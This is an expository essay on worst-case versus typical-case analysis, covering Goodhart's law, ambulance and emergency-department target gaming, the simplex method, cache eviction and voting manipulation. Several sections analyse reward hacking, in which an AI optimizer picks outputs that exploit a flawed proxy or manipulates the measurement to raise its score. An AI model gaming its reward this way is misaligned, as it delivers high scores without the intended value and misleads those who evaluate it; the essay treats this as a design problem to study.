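# Worst-case and typical-case analysis as guides to designing mechanisms and rewards

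## Average cases, worst cases and the cases an optimizer selects

Worst-case analysis evaluates a design by its performance on the least favourable input or environment it might face, while typical-case analysis uses inputs from a stated or observed distribution. Computer scientists, economists and AI researchers use both, and the two can lead to opposite choices. Theorists have proved that almost every voting rule is manipulable, meaning that some voter can, in some situation, gain by misreporting a preference, and that almost every stand-in reward for an AI system is hackable, which roughly means that it ranks some pair of behaviours in the wrong order. Yet many voting rules and rewards work adequately. Designers therefore need to know when a worst-case theorem should change what they build and when they can rely on the typical case.

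A mechanism is a set of rules that turns what people report or do into an outcome. An auction turns bids into a sale, and a voting rule turns ballots into a winner. The true objective is what the designer wants the mechanism to achieve. Designers can seldom measure it in full, so they reward a proxy, a measurable stand-in. For example, IBM once paid its programmers by the line of code, according to the LessWrong article *Goodhart's Curse*. Training an AI system has the same structure. It adjusts a policy, a rule for how an agent acts in each situation, to earn more reward. Nobody can write a reward that perfectly captures a complex real-world task, so Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, suggest treating the reward as a proxy for the true objective rather than its definition.

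Designers also differ in how they handle what they don't know. Some rely on a prior, the set of probabilities a designer assigns to unknown facts before observing anything. Others seek the best guarantee, where a guarantee is the lowest payoff a design can yield over a stated set of environments. The two approaches can lead to different choices even in a tiny problem. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans 2026) describes a choice between two actions in a world with two possible states, where each kind of mistake has its own loss. Suppose a false alarm brings a loss of 1 and a missed case a loss of 4. A designer who minimizes expected loss should raise the alarm whenever the probability of a real case exceeds 1/(1 + 4), or one in five. With a prior of one in ten, raising the alarm has an expected loss of 0.9 and staying silent has an expected loss of 0.4,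 so this designer stays silent. A designer who wants the best guarantee doesn't use the prior and compares only the worst outcomes, a loss of 1 from raising the alarm and a loss of 4 from staying silent, so this designer raises the alarm.

### Goodhart's law

The saying that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who describes its origin in his 1997 memoir, *Whither Now?*. Around 1970, at the Bank of England, Goodhart estimated how much money the public would want to hold at given incomes and interest rates. The relation looked stable, and the Bank used it as one argument for giving up direct controls on lending and relying on interest rates instead. Within a couple of years, the relation had broken down for broad money, the Bank's preferred indicator, though it held for a narrower definition of money. Critics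 blamed lax policy, but Goodhart attributed much of the breakdown to the new regime, which encouraged banks to compete for deposits by offering much better rates. Other countries had similar trouble, and the worst breakdown almost always came in whichever definition of money the central bank had chosen to watch. Goodhart turned this observation into what he later called a "jocular footnote" for a conference in 1975.

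Ambulance response times are a more everyday example, in which the proxy did some good as well as going wrong. In the early 2000s the government wanted English ambulance services to reach 75% of calls that might be immediately life-threatening within eight minutes. The true objective was to save lives, and it was plausible that faster responses would do so. Among Scottish patients with cardiac arrest whom crews had reached within 14 minutes, only 6% survived to leave hospital, and researchers estimated that arrival within eight or five minutes would raise the figure to between 8% and 10%. From 2002 the government published star ratings for each service, and chief executives of failing services risked losing their jobs. Bevan and Hamblin (2009), in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, report that 3 of 32 services met the target in 2000–2001 and 26 of 31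 in 2004–2005.

Some of that improvement came from altered records. Staff in around a third of the services had "corrected" response times by hand, and charts of the recorded times show suspicious jumps at exactly eight minutes. Services also decided which calls counted as life-threatening, and the share varied fivefold between them. Staff commonly felt that arriving in 8.01 minutes counted as a failure even if they saved the patient. But inspectors estimated that the corrections added at most 6% to a service's performance, while performance had risen by up to 20% since 1999, so crews really were arriving sooner. The targets covered only the speed of response, not whether more patients survived. Bevan and Hamblin wanted to measure how often crews restored a patient's circulation after cardiac arrest as well, partly to expose gaming.

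Hamblin and Shuker (2020), in *Beyond Targets*, think it is common for a target to bring genuine progress at first and for gaming then to exaggerate it. New Zealand's emergency departments fit this pattern. From 2009 they had to admit, discharge or transfer 95% of patients within six hours. *Gaming New Zealand's Emergency Department Target* (Tenbensel, Jones and colleagues, 2019) examined recorded stays of 360 to 369 minutes at four hospitals. If stays were recorded accurately, about 10% of these would be exactly 360 minutes, the six-hour limit, but at one hospital the share peaked at 24%. Gaming grew after the real gains had come, as hospitals opened or enlarged short-stay units. Staff could move patients there when they were about to exceed the limit, which raised the score without shortening anyone's care.

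### Who picks the case

The harm an imperfect proxy does depends on who or what selects the cases in which it matters. If those cases arise by chance, it is natural to judge the proxy by the average value of the true objective over ordinary behaviour. Estimating that average requires a prior or a record of how people or programs usually act.

If an adversary picks the cases, the designer should look at the minimum of the true objective over all possible behaviour. An adversary is an opponent who acts in order to lower the true objective. Worst-case analysis of algorithms treats every input as if an adversary had chosen it. Roughgarden (2020), in *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms (Introduction)*, illustrates the method with two ways to sort a list of *n* items. InsertionSort needs time proportional to *n* if the list is already in order, but in general time proportional to *n*².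 MergeSort needs time proportional to *n* log *n* whatever the order, so it has the better guarantee. Such a guarantee is useful because whoever uses the routine need not know which lists will turn up. But it rests on what Roughgarden calls the "Murphy's Law" model, in which someone studies the algorithm and then constructs the input that hurts it most. He finds that model "rather paranoid and incoherent" outside security applications.

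A proxy optimizer selects the behaviour that scores highest on the proxy, whatever its value under the true objective, so a designer needs to estimate that value rather than the average or the worst case. *Goodhart's Curse*, whose title is a term coined by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, compares such an optimizer to a genie that has no malice and simply looks for very high scores. Those scores are unusually likely to occur where the proxy overstates the true value.

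Picking the action with the highest estimated value can favor bad actions even when every estimate is unbiased. Suppose five actions are each worth $10, with estimates that have a standard deviation of $2, and five more are each worth −$20, with estimates that have a standard deviation of $100. Someone who picks the highest of the ten estimates will choose a bad action about nine times in ten, because the estimates for the bad actions vary much more. *Optimization Amplifies*, a 2018 essay by Scott Garrabrant, makes the general point with random numbers. A draw from a standard normal distribution exceeds 4 only a few times in 100,000, but the largest of a million draws almost certainly exceeds it. Garrabrant stresses that any strong optimization inflates small probabilities in this way, whether or not anyone is hostile.

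The word "adversarial" causes some confusion here. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which optimization breaks the link between a goal and a proxy:

- **Regressional:** the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting high scores also selects lucky noise.
- **Extremal:** selection moves into a region where the old relation fails, as when the wind is stronger than a gauge can register.
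- **Causal:** the designer's own action changes the relation, as when a mass of windmills alters the wind that the designer had measured.
- **Adversarial:** another agent, with different goals, causes the collapse.

The adversarial kind includes cases without enmity, such as the story, possibly a legend, of people in colonial India who bred cobras to collect a British bounty on dead ones. Those breeders were proxy optimizers, because they wanted the money and had no interest in the number of snakes. Cancelling the bounty removes their reason to breed snakes, but it would do nothing about a real adversary. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses "adversarial" differently, for a policy that actively manipulates the proxy, and warns that its experimental results may not extend to models capable of that. Such a policy is still a proxy optimizer if it manipulates the measurement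 only to raise its score.

### A thousand possible outputs

Suppose an AI system can give 1,000 possible outputs to a request. For 900 of them, the proxy score equals the true value, with an average of 4 and a maximum of 8. Another 98 are excellent, with a proxy score and true value of 9. One is an exploit, with a proxy score of 10 and a true value of −5. The last is a disaster, with a proxy score of 2 and a true value of −100.

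A random choice is worth, on average, (900 × 4 + 98 × 9 − 5 − 100) / 1,000, or about 4.4. An adversary picks the disaster, which is worth −100. A proxy optimizer that examines all 1,000 outputs picks the exploit, which is worth −5. It never picks the disaster, because at least 99 other outputs score higher.

Most real searches are partial, so suppose the optimizer draws *n* outputs at random, with replacement, and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The exploit is missing from all *n* draws with probability 0.999ⁿ. If the exploit is drawn, the optimizer selects it and gets a true value of −5. If it isn't, and *n* is more than about 50, the draws almost certainly include at least one excellent output, and the optimizer gets a true value of 9. The expected true value is very nearly 14 × 0.999ⁿ − 5. The table gives the results for this example and for a second version in which the exploit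 has a proxy score of 8.5 instead of 10.

| Choice of output | True value, exploit scores 10 | True value, exploit scores 8.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One random draw | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Best by proxy of 100 draws | 7.7 | 9.0 |
| Best by proxy of 1,000 draws | 0.15 | 9.0 |
| Best by proxy of 5,000 draws | −4.9 | 9.0 |
| Best by proxy of all outputs | −5 | 9 |
| Adversary's choice | −100 | −100 |

In the original version, a little search helps a good deal, raising the expected value to about 8.5 somewhere between 20 and 35 draws, but the value falls after that. Beyond roughly 400 draws, choosing by the proxy does worse than picking at random, and beyond about 1,030 the expected value is negative. Ordinary testing would probably give no warning. A tester who inspects 100 random outputs has about an 82% chance of seeing neither the exploit nor the disaster, in which case the proxy and true value agree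 every time. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), typical outputs avoid the extremal kind of failure, but optimizing too hard leads out of the typical range.

The second version changes only one proxy score. A full search now selects one of the 98 excellent outputs. The proxy is still hackable, since it ranks the exploit above all 900 ordinary outputs, though those are worth nine points more on average. But extra search now protects against the exploit, which wins about four times in 1,000 if the optimizer makes 10 draws and fewer than four times in a million if it makes 100.

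A flawed proxy does not always fail when it is strongly optimized. *The reverse Goodhart problem* distinguishes two claims that people often conflate. The first is nearly a tautology: maximizing a proxy achieves less than maximizing the true goal directly. The second is the substantive claim that maximizing the proxy hard enough eventually makes the true goal decline, which is false for some pairs of goal and proxy. For example, *Goodhart's Curse* itself acknowledges that if goal and proxy follow a joint normal distribution with a positive correlation, the highest proxy score remains the best bet for a high true value, although the true value will usually be less extreme than the score.

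Whether optimizing a proxy is harmless or harmful depends largely on how often the proxy is wrong by a huge amount. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the discrepancy between proxy and goal. They call Goodhart's law weak when over-optimizing the proxy is useless for the goal and strong when it does harm, which is more likely with long tails. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), reviewing this line of work, notes that the thickness of the goal's own tail also matters. But these results are about distributions whose far tails a designer rarely knows, and the exploit in the example is a single output in a thousand.

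The average and the minimum are the same in both versions, at 4.4 and −100, so a designer could not tell from either figure that the result of full search had risen from −5 to 9. Someone who watched the minimum would repair the disaster first, which would not help a designer whose system searches by proxy. But outside an invented example, nobody has a list of outputs with their true values. A designer can estimate an average by sampling and can sometimes prove a guarantee, whereas finding the output that scores highest on the proxy may take a search as thorough as the optimizer's own. This is one reason to fall back on the minimum, which is a lower bound however the case is picked. Advocates of a security mindset, the habit of asking how a system could fail and withholding trust until there is an answer, often recommend assuming the worst, but *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, a 2021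 essay, objects that people conflate several distinct reasons for doing so. Chance, an adversary and an indifferent optimizer call for different precautions, so which of the three judgements fits depends on which of these the designer faces.

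## The simplex method and memory caching: working algorithms that worst-case theory misjudged

Linear programming means making a linear function as large as possible within linear constraints. A factory deciding how much of each product to make with limited labour and materials faces such a problem. The constraints enclose a region with flat sides, and some corner of that region normally gives the best solution. The simplex method, which George Dantzig introduced in 1947, moves along the edges from corner to better corner until no neighbouring corner is better. When several edges lead to better corners, a pivot rule determines which one to take. According to Roughgarden, the method routinely solves problems with millions of variables and constraints. Drawing on decades of practical experience, Bach and Huiberts (2025) note in *Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method* that the number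 of steps grows roughly in proportion to the problem's dimensions.

In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty constructed linear programs on which the simplex method can be very slow. The first variable lies between 0 and 1, and each later variable *x*ⱼ lies between ε*x*ⱼ₋₁ and 1 − ε*x*ⱼ₋₁, where ε is a fixed number below one half. The goal is to maximize the last variable. The region is a slightly squashed cube. With three variables and ε = 1/4, the last variable equals 0, 1/16, 3/16, 1/4, 3/4, 13/16, 15/16 and 1 at the eight corners. A single edge joins the lowest corner to the highest, but the method can instead climb through all eight in turn. With *d* variables the long path visits 2ᵈ corners, which is more than 10¹⁵ for 50 variables. Theorists have since found linear programs that force exponentially many steps under almost every major pivot rule.

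The ellipsoid method has a far better worst-case guarantee than the simplex method. In 1979 Leonid Khachiyan proved that it solves every linear program in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. A designer who went by worst-case bounds alone would have replaced the simplex method with the ellipsoid method, which is much slower in practice. Interior-point methods, which date from 1984, have a polynomial guarantee and are also fast in practice, but the simplex method remains essential to linear programming software.

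### Adding noise to the worst case

The simplex method does better in average-case analysis. In the 1970s and 1980s, several researchers proved that versions of it take polynomial time on average over various kinds of random linear programs. But real programs differ greatly from random ones. In most real programs, fewer than 0.1% of the coefficients differ from zero, whereas a program with coefficients drawn from a normal distribution has no zeros. Good average performance on random programs is therefore weak evidence of how the method will perform on the programs that a factory or an airline needs to solve.

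Spielman and Teng (2008), in *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, proposed a compromise, which they had first presented in 2001. An adversary picks any linear program, however contrived. Chance then adds a little independent, normally distributed noise to the numbers in the constraints. The analyst averages the running time over the noise, and finally looks for the program that makes this average as large as possible. If *T*(*x*) is the running time on input *x*, *g* is the random noise and σ sets its size relative to the input, the smoothed running time is

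max over *x* of E[*T*(*x* + σ‖*x*‖*g*)].

As σ shrinks to zero, the smoothed running time becomes the ordinary worst-case running time. When σ is so large that the noise overwhelms the data, it becomes an average over random linear programs. Spielman and Teng proved that a version of the simplex method has a smoothed running time polynomial in the size of the program and in 1/σ. Some programs still make this version slow, but a small random change to their coefficients usually makes them fast to solve.

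The original bound was far too loose to predict running times. For *d* variables, *n* constraints and noise level σ, it was proportional to σ⁻³⁰*d*⁵⁵*n*⁸⁶, so halving the noise multiplied the bound by about a billion. Bach and Huiberts have reduced the bound on the number of steps to roughly σ^(−1/2)*d*^(11/4), times a power of log *n*, so halving the noise multiplies it by about 1.4. They also proved that no simplex method can have a step count that depends much less on the noise.

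Smoothed analysis is one of several semi-random models, in which the input is partly random and partly chosen by an adversary. In another, the adversary picks a set of numbers, which then arrive in random order. In a third, a random network contains a hidden group of nodes, all linked to one another, and the adversary may delete links outside the group. These deletions can defeat simple algorithms that rely on the rest of the network being random, even though they ought to make the group easier to find. The adversary's part discourages designers from tailoring an algorithm too closely to one distribution, and the random part rules out inputs that would have to be contrived in every detail. Theorists have since applied smoothed analysis to many other problems, including elections.

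### What the solvers do

Bach, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Smoothed Analysis*, doubt that noise in the data explains the simplex method's speed. Noise makes zero coefficients nonzero, so the programs that smoothed analysis covers still don't look like real ones. Restricting the noise to the nonzero coefficients doesn't help, because Klee and Minty's construction with ε = 1/4 still takes exponential time under one well-known pivot rule after small changes of that kind. The theory also gives better bounds when there is more noise, whereas software manuals advise users to enter their data as precisely as possible. Real coefficients can also depend on each other in ways that independent noise would destroy. In one constraint of a standard test problem, changing the coefficients at random by as little as 0.1% made the original solution violate the constraint by 150% on average.

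Bach and colleagues propose an alternative, "by-the-book" analysis, which models the software as well as the data. They read the source code of two open-source solvers and the manuals of two commercial ones, and interviewed developers. Solvers accept small violations of the constraints, commonly around one part in a million. Every major modern simplex solver also adds random noise to the problem's limits, which developers had found by experience made it faster. Bach and colleagues proved that a simplex method with such noise takes a polynomial expected number of steps if the problem is well scaled. They checked the scaling assumption on public collections of problems, and found that most problems in one large collection satisfied it comfortably.

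The proof closes only part of the gap between theory and practice. It assumes exact arithmetic and a pivot rule chosen partly because it is easier to analyse, and its bound grows faster than the roughly linear number of steps observed in practice. But it no longer requires the user's data to be noisy.

A more recent result sharpens the contrast between textbook and software. Kalai (2026) recounts in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* that on November 24, 2026, OpenAI released a disproof of the conjecture that a path of polynomial length always joins any two corners of such a region. The textbook simplex method, which moves only between exact corners, therefore cannot run in polynomial time on every input, whatever its pivot rule. OpenAI also released an algorithm for linear programming in which the number of arithmetic operations is polynomial however many digits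 the data have. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, sees little practical relevance in the disproof. The smallest region it constructs has 10^(10¹⁹) dimensions, and real solvers don't keep to exact corners.

### Which page to evict

Memory caching presents a different problem, which is that worst-case analysis can't be used to rank the candidate algorithms. A computer keeps a few blocks of data, called pages, in a small, fast memory called the cache. When a program requests a page that isn't in the cache, a page fault occurs, and the computer must fetch the page from slow memory, evicting another if the cache is full. The least recently used (LRU) policy evicts the page that has gone longest without a request, while first-in first-out (FIFO) evicts the page that entered the cache earliest.

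Suppose the cache holds two pages and a program requests A, B, A, C, A. When C arrives, LRU evicts B, so A is still in the cache for the final request. FIFO evicts A, because A entered first, and the final request causes a fault. Real programs tend to return to pages they have just used, a pattern called locality of reference, so LRU typically produces fewer faults than FIFO.

Worst-case analysis doesn't capture this difference. Against any deterministic policy with room for *k* pages, an adversary with only *k* + 1 pages can always request the one that is missing, so every request is a fault under both LRU and FIFO. A policy given the same sequence in advance would fault on at most one request in *k*, so the sequence is bad for the policy it was chosen against but not for every policy.

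In 2005 Susanne Albers and colleagues found a bound that does separate the two policies, and Roughgarden presents it as a model of how to refine worst-case analysis. They kept the adversary but limited it to sequences with a stated amount of locality. Let *f*(*n*) be the largest number of different pages that may occur in any *n* consecutive requests, and let *f*⁻¹(*k* + 1) be the length of the shortest run that can contain *k* + 1 different pages. If new pages turn up ever more slowly as the run gets longer, then over a long sequence the fraction of LRU's requests that are faults is at most

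α = (*k* − 1) / (*f*⁻¹(*k* + 1) − 2).

No deterministic policy has a better guarantee, and for some choices of *f* and *k* FIFO does worse.

For example, let *f*(*n*) be the square root of *n*, rounded up, so that 10,000 consecutive requests involve at most 100 different pages. With a cache of 100 pages, the shortest run that can contain 101 different pages has 10,001 requests. LRU therefore faults on at most 99/9,999, or 1/101, of requests, which is just under 1%. If there is no locality, so that *f*(*n*) = *n*, the same formula gives 99/99, which is the useless 100% again. A designer can choose between these figures by examining a log of real requests, without assigning a probability to every possible sequence.

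### Three uses of a worst-case bound

Roughgarden gives three reasons for analysing an algorithm, and worst-case analysis serves some better than others. The first is to predict performance. A worst-case bound does this well only if the algorithm takes about the same time on all inputs of a given size, as MergeSort does, and it does this badly for the simplex method and for caching. The second is to rank algorithms. Roughgarden gives worst-case analysis a "middling grade" here because it ranks algorithms well for many textbook problems, but wrongly places the ellipsoid method above the simplex method and doesn't distinguish LRU from FIFO. The third is to help people invent algorithms, which is where worst-case analysis does best. For over half a century, researchers trying to improve worst-case bounds have produced thousands of new algorithms, many of them useful in practice.

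Hardness theorems also help inventors by showing when to stop looking for a better guarantee. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Roughly, the conjecture is that a certain problem about satisfying many constraints at once can be extremely hard even to approximate poorly (*As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof, Researchers Raced*, Quanta Magazine, 2026). The main consequence, as Aaronson describes it in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), is that for a whole range of optimization problems, it is NP-hard to do even slightly better than one standard technique, semidefinite programming. Unless P = NP, which few theorists believe, no polynomial-time algorithm can achieve that improvement on every input.

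Such a theorem implies that every fast algorithm fails on some input, but not that users will often meet one. For example, almost every natural version of the problem of sorting data points into clusters is NP-hard, yet simple methods regularly find sensible clusters in real data. Roughgarden suggests that clustering may be hard only when it doesn't matter, because the difficult inputs may be those with no meaningful clusters to find.

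NP-hardness also doesn't settle how slow the worst case is. Later in October, OpenAI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, a widely used assumption about 3-SAT, a standard NP-hard problem. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes the new algorithm, whose running time grows more slowly than any exponential 2^(*cn*) with *c* above zero, though still faster than any polynomial. When the mathematician Jack Edmonds looked for a word for a good algorithm in 1965, he began from the dictionary's practical sense of "efficient", "adequate in operation or performance". Recht (2026), in *Galactus the Devourer*, blames complexity theory for pursuing puzzles it invented and forgetting the practical problem behind them. That criticism seems too harsh on a field that has produced so many useful algorithms, but it is a fair warning against treating a hardness theorem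 as a forecast of how algorithms will perform in practice.

### When the input responds to the design

Sorting illustrates Roughgarden's objection that the "Murphy's Law" model is incoherent as well as paranoid. QuickSort repeatedly splits a list around one of its entries. As Roughgarden (2020) points out in *Distributional Analysis*, a list that is already in order is among QuickSort's worst inputs if it always splits around the first entry. The same list is the best possible input for InsertionSort. Comparing the two algorithms by their worst cases therefore means comparing them on different data, even though the lists a business needs to sort don't depend on which algorithm its programmer picks.

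This objection is strong when the input is independent of the design, but it loses its force when someone chooses the input after seeing the algorithm. Researchers do this deliberately, for example with the travelling salesman problem, the problem of finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities. A standard method starts by allowing several separate loops and then adds constraints to rule them out. Vercesi and Buchanan (2026), in *TSP instances that require exponentially many subtour elimination constraints*, constructed sets of cities for which the number of necessary constraints grows exponentially. The solving time of Concorde, a powerful program for the problem, also grows exponentially on these sets. A company that let its rivals choose the map therefore couldn't rely on Concorde's good record on ordinary maps.

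People can also respond to a design in ways that help it. Experts who write linear programs follow the solver's manual and choose units that keep the numbers within a convenient range. The inputs Bach and colleagues studied suit the simplex method partly because users want it to succeed.

Randomness inside the algorithm offers some protection whatever the user's motives. No list is reliably bad for QuickSort if it chooses its splitting entries at random. Similarly, a solver that adds its own noise does so after receiving the problem, so Bach and colleagues' guarantee covers even a malicious problem if it is well scaled. But both guarantees concern the average over the random draws, and they weaken if someone can rerun the algorithm and keep the result they like. On average, at most one run in 1,000 takes more than 1,000 times the expected time, but someone who makes 10,000 runs may find as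 many as ten such runs.

A proxy optimizer also responds to the design, but it searches for high scores rather than failures. Suppose a program is rewarded for a low fault rate, the fraction of its requests that are page faults, while the true objective is to spend less time waiting for slow memory. The program can issue every request 100 times in a row. Only the first of each hundred can be a fault, so the fault rate is at most 1% whatever pages the program needs. The repeats don't reduce the number of pages it must fetch from slow memory, and they take extra time.

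The bound of Albers and colleagues holds for this padded sequence because it concerns fault rates, not useful work. A log of ordinary programs would not reveal the problem, because nobody had a reason to pad their requests. The classic worst case, in which every request is a fault, would not reveal it either, because the padded sequence has a low fault rate. To find the problem, the designer has to check which sequences score best and whether they are useful. Here that check suggests a better measure, the total time needed to finish a fixed task, which padding can only increase.

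## Voting rules: always manipulable, but how often and by whom

Voters can sometimes get a result they prefer by misreporting their preferences, and in the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that hardly any voting rule prevents this. Suppose each of *n* voters ranks *k* candidates. One ranking from each voter makes up a profile, and the rule picks a single winner for every possible profile. The rule is manipulable if, in at least one profile, some voter could get a winner they truly prefer by submitting a false ranking while all the other ballots stay the same. As stated in *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality* (Mossel and Rácz, 2018), the theorem is that any rule under which at least three candidates can win is manipulable, unless it is a dictatorship, in which one voter's ballot alone determines the outcome.

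Both exceptions are real. Majority vote between two candidates gives nobody a reason to lie, and neither does a rule that always elects one particular voter's favourite. The theorem also assumes that voters may hold any ranking whatever. If they all judge candidates by their position on a single scale, such as the level of tax, some rules make honesty everyone's best policy, as Walsh (2010) notes in *Is Computational Complexity a Barrier to Manipulation?*

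The Borda count, which dates from the 18th century, is easy to manipulate. With four candidates, each ballot gives three points to its first choice, two to its second, one to its third and none to its last. Suppose a committee of five has these true preferences:

| Members | True ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | A, B, C, D |
| 3 and 4 | B, A, C, D |
| 5 | C, B, A, D |

If everyone votes honestly, B wins with 12 points to 11 for A, 7 for C and none for D. But if member 1 submits the ranking A, C, D, B instead, B loses two points and A wins by 11 to 10. Members 2, 3 and 4 can do the same, each ranking their favourite's main rival last and C second. If all four do so, C wins with 11 points, ahead of B with 8 and A with 7, although four of the five members honestly rank C third. *AI's War on Manipulation* (Faliszewski and Procaccia, 2010) describes a fictional country where the same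 thing happens with 209 voters, and the winner is the first choice of only seven.

The theorem guarantees only that at least one manipulable profile exists. This committee has 24⁵, or nearly eight million, possible profiles, and the theorem would be true if only one of them were manipulable. It also doesn't establish how hard it is to work out the right false ballot, as *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) points out in applying voting theory to the leaderboards that rank AI systems. Member 1 had to know how the others would vote and then do some arithmetic. Researchers have tried to measure how much the theorem matters in practice by studying how hard that calculation is, how often profiles are manipulable, and how often manipulators succeed when they know only part of what member 1 knew.

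### Hardness as a shield

In 1989 John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick proposed that a manipulable rule might be safe in practice if nobody could compute a manipulation in a reasonable time. According to Faliszewski and Procaccia, the three researchers' first result was discouraging because, for the Borda count and many other rules, a simple procedure finds a ballot with which a single voter can make a chosen candidate win, if such a ballot exists. The voter puts the chosen candidate first, then fills each lower position with any remaining candidate who would not overtake the chosen one from there. If no remaining candidate fits a position, no ballot will work.

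In the committee, the other four ballots give A 8 points, B 10, C 6 and D none. Member 1 puts A first, which brings A to 11. Putting B second would bring B to 12, so Member 1 can instead put C second, D third and B last.

Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick found a rule that is NP-hard to manipulate, a variant of a rule based on head-to-head contests with an elaborate way of breaking ties. In 1991 Bartholdi and James Orlin proved the same of the widely used single transferable vote. When there is one winner, this rule is also called instant runoff, and it repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places and transfers those ballots to their next choice until someone has a majority. Australia elects its House of Representatives this way. The rule seems to be hard to manipulate partly because a small change in one round can alter who survives into later ones.

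But NP-hardness is a weaker protection than it sounds. The designer needs the manipulator's problem to be hard in nearly every election, and NP-hardness implies only that it is hard in some. Worst-case theory, which was too pessimistic about the simplex method, is therefore too optimistic about preventing manipulation. The theorem also concerns a growing number of candidates. With six candidates there are only 720 possible rankings, and a computer that has the other ballots can try them all.

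Walsh tested how well computational hardness protects elections from manipulation in practice, using the single transferable vote and the veto rule. Under the veto rule, each voter votes against one candidate and the candidate with the fewest vetoes wins. Manipulating it is NP-hard for a coalition whose members' votes carry different weights. Walsh generated elections with independent and correlated random votes, added samples from real voting records, and measured how much searching a computer needed to find a manipulation or prove that none existed. Of many millions of elections, almost all were easy to manipulate or easy to prove safe. Even the worst-case bound on the search for the single transferable vote is fairly mild, since it grows as 1.62 to the power of the number of candidates, so ten extra candidates multiply it by about 125.

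Manipulation is harder to coordinate for a coalition than for a single voter, but simple methods do well there too. For the Borda count, Faliszewski and Procaccia describe a greedy algorithm that sometimes misses a manipulation available to a coalition. When it does, adding one more member to the coalition always lets it succeed, so it can fail only when the coalition is barely large enough. In 2010 they concluded that all the work so far suggested that no reasonable rule is usually hard to manipulate, but they did not consider the matter settled because most of the general results assumed random votes.

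### Counting manipulable profiles

A manipulable rule might still be safe if manipulable profiles were so rare that a committee would never encounter one. Measuring how rare they are requires a probability for each profile. In *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives*, Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues (2011) assumed the simplest distribution, in which each voter independently picks any ranking with equal probability. They point out that no theorem of this kind could hold for every distribution, since for any rule one can construct a distribution under which only non-manipulable profiles occur.

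Their theorem covers elections with three candidates. Let ε measure how far the rule is from a dictatorship and from a rule under which only two candidates can win, as the smallest fraction of profiles whose outcome one would have to change to turn it into either. Now draw a profile at random, and let one voter replace their true ranking with a random one. If *M*ᵢ is the probability that this gives voter *i* a better outcome, then

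*M*₁ + *M*₂ + … + *M*ₙ ≥ *C*ε⁶,

where *C* is a constant that doesn't depend on the rule or the number of voters. So for a fixed ε, the average voter's chance of gaining from a blind lie falls no faster than 1/*n*. But the proof gives an extremely small value for *C*. Friedgut and colleagues also give a version with more usable numbers, in which the lower bound is about 10⁻⁸ε⁶/*n*⁶. With 100 voters and ε = 0.1, that is 10⁻²⁶.

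Mossel and Rácz proved a similar theorem for any number of candidates from three upwards. They define ε as the smallest fraction of profiles whose outcome one would have to change to make the rule non-manipulable. If votes are uniformly random, the fraction of profiles that are manipulable is at least

ε¹⁵ / (10³⁹ *n*⁶⁷ *k*¹⁶⁶).

This bound is polynomial in *n* and *k*, so the manipulable fraction can't shrink exponentially as the election grows. Manipulation also takes little skill, because picking a random voter and shuffling four neighbouring candidates on that voter's ballot succeeds with a probability that has a similar polynomial bound. In this sense, computational hardness can't fully protect a rule that is far from the exceptions, because a computer that guesses repeatedly can find some of its manipulations.

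For an actual election, though, the bound is too small to help a committee decide whether to worry about manipulation. With ε = 0.1, 100 voters and three candidates, the numerator is 10⁻¹⁵ and the denominator is 10³⁹ × 10¹³⁴ × 10⁷⁹, so the guaranteed fraction is about 10⁻²⁶⁷. The original Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem guarantees one manipulable profile out of 6¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁷⁸, which already implies a fraction of at least 10⁻⁷⁸. The newer bound becomes the stronger of the two only at about 400 voters, when both are near 10⁻³⁰⁷. Mossel and Rácz say that their bounds are not tight and that they did not try to optimize them, because they aimed to show that a polynomial bound exists.

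The real frequency is much higher. *The Impact of a Coalition* (Xia, 2023) proved that for many common rules, including the Borda count and the single transferable vote, the probability that some single voter can manipulate a uniformly random profile is proportional to 1/√*n*. This is because one voter can change the result only if the leading candidates are almost tied. If 100 people each toss a fair coin, the chance of an exactly even split is about 8%, and with 10,000 people it is about 0.8%. The constants differ between rules, but manipulable profiles are not rare in a committee and become rare only slowly as the electorate grows.

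The probability that a coalition of up to *B* voters can manipulate an election with *n* voters is proportional to *B*/√*n* until it levels off. With 10,000 voters, a coalition needs roughly 100 members to have a substantial chance. Xia found that a more damaging manipulation, which makes the last-placed of *k* candidates win, has a probability proportional to (*B*/√*n*)ᵏ⁻¹ under the Borda count and most other rules that award points by position. With four candidates, 10,000 voters and a lone manipulator, that probability is on the order of one in a million, compared with one in 100 for a manipulation of any kind.

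### Large elections with noisy voters

Uniformly random votes are a poor model of an electorate, because real candidates differ in popularity. Xia therefore also analysed a semi-random model, in the spirit of smoothed analysis. An adversary picks each voter's probability distribution over rankings from a permitted set, and the voters then draw their rankings independently. For many common rules and a large class of permitted sets, the highest probability of manipulation the adversary can achieve is still proportional to *B*/√*n*.

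This result assumes that voters vote independently, given their distributions, and that every voter has at least some fixed positive probability of submitting each possible ranking. Even a party's most loyal member must have some chance of ranking its candidate last. Xia partly relaxes both assumptions by adding a second adversary, who may alter a fixed share of the votes after seeing them. However small that share is, the probability of manipulation then no longer falls towards zero as the electorate grows. Random fluctuations in a vote of a million people are about 1,000 votes, whereas an adversary who controls 1% of the ballots can change 10,000, so a coordinated minority can create the close result that manipulators need.

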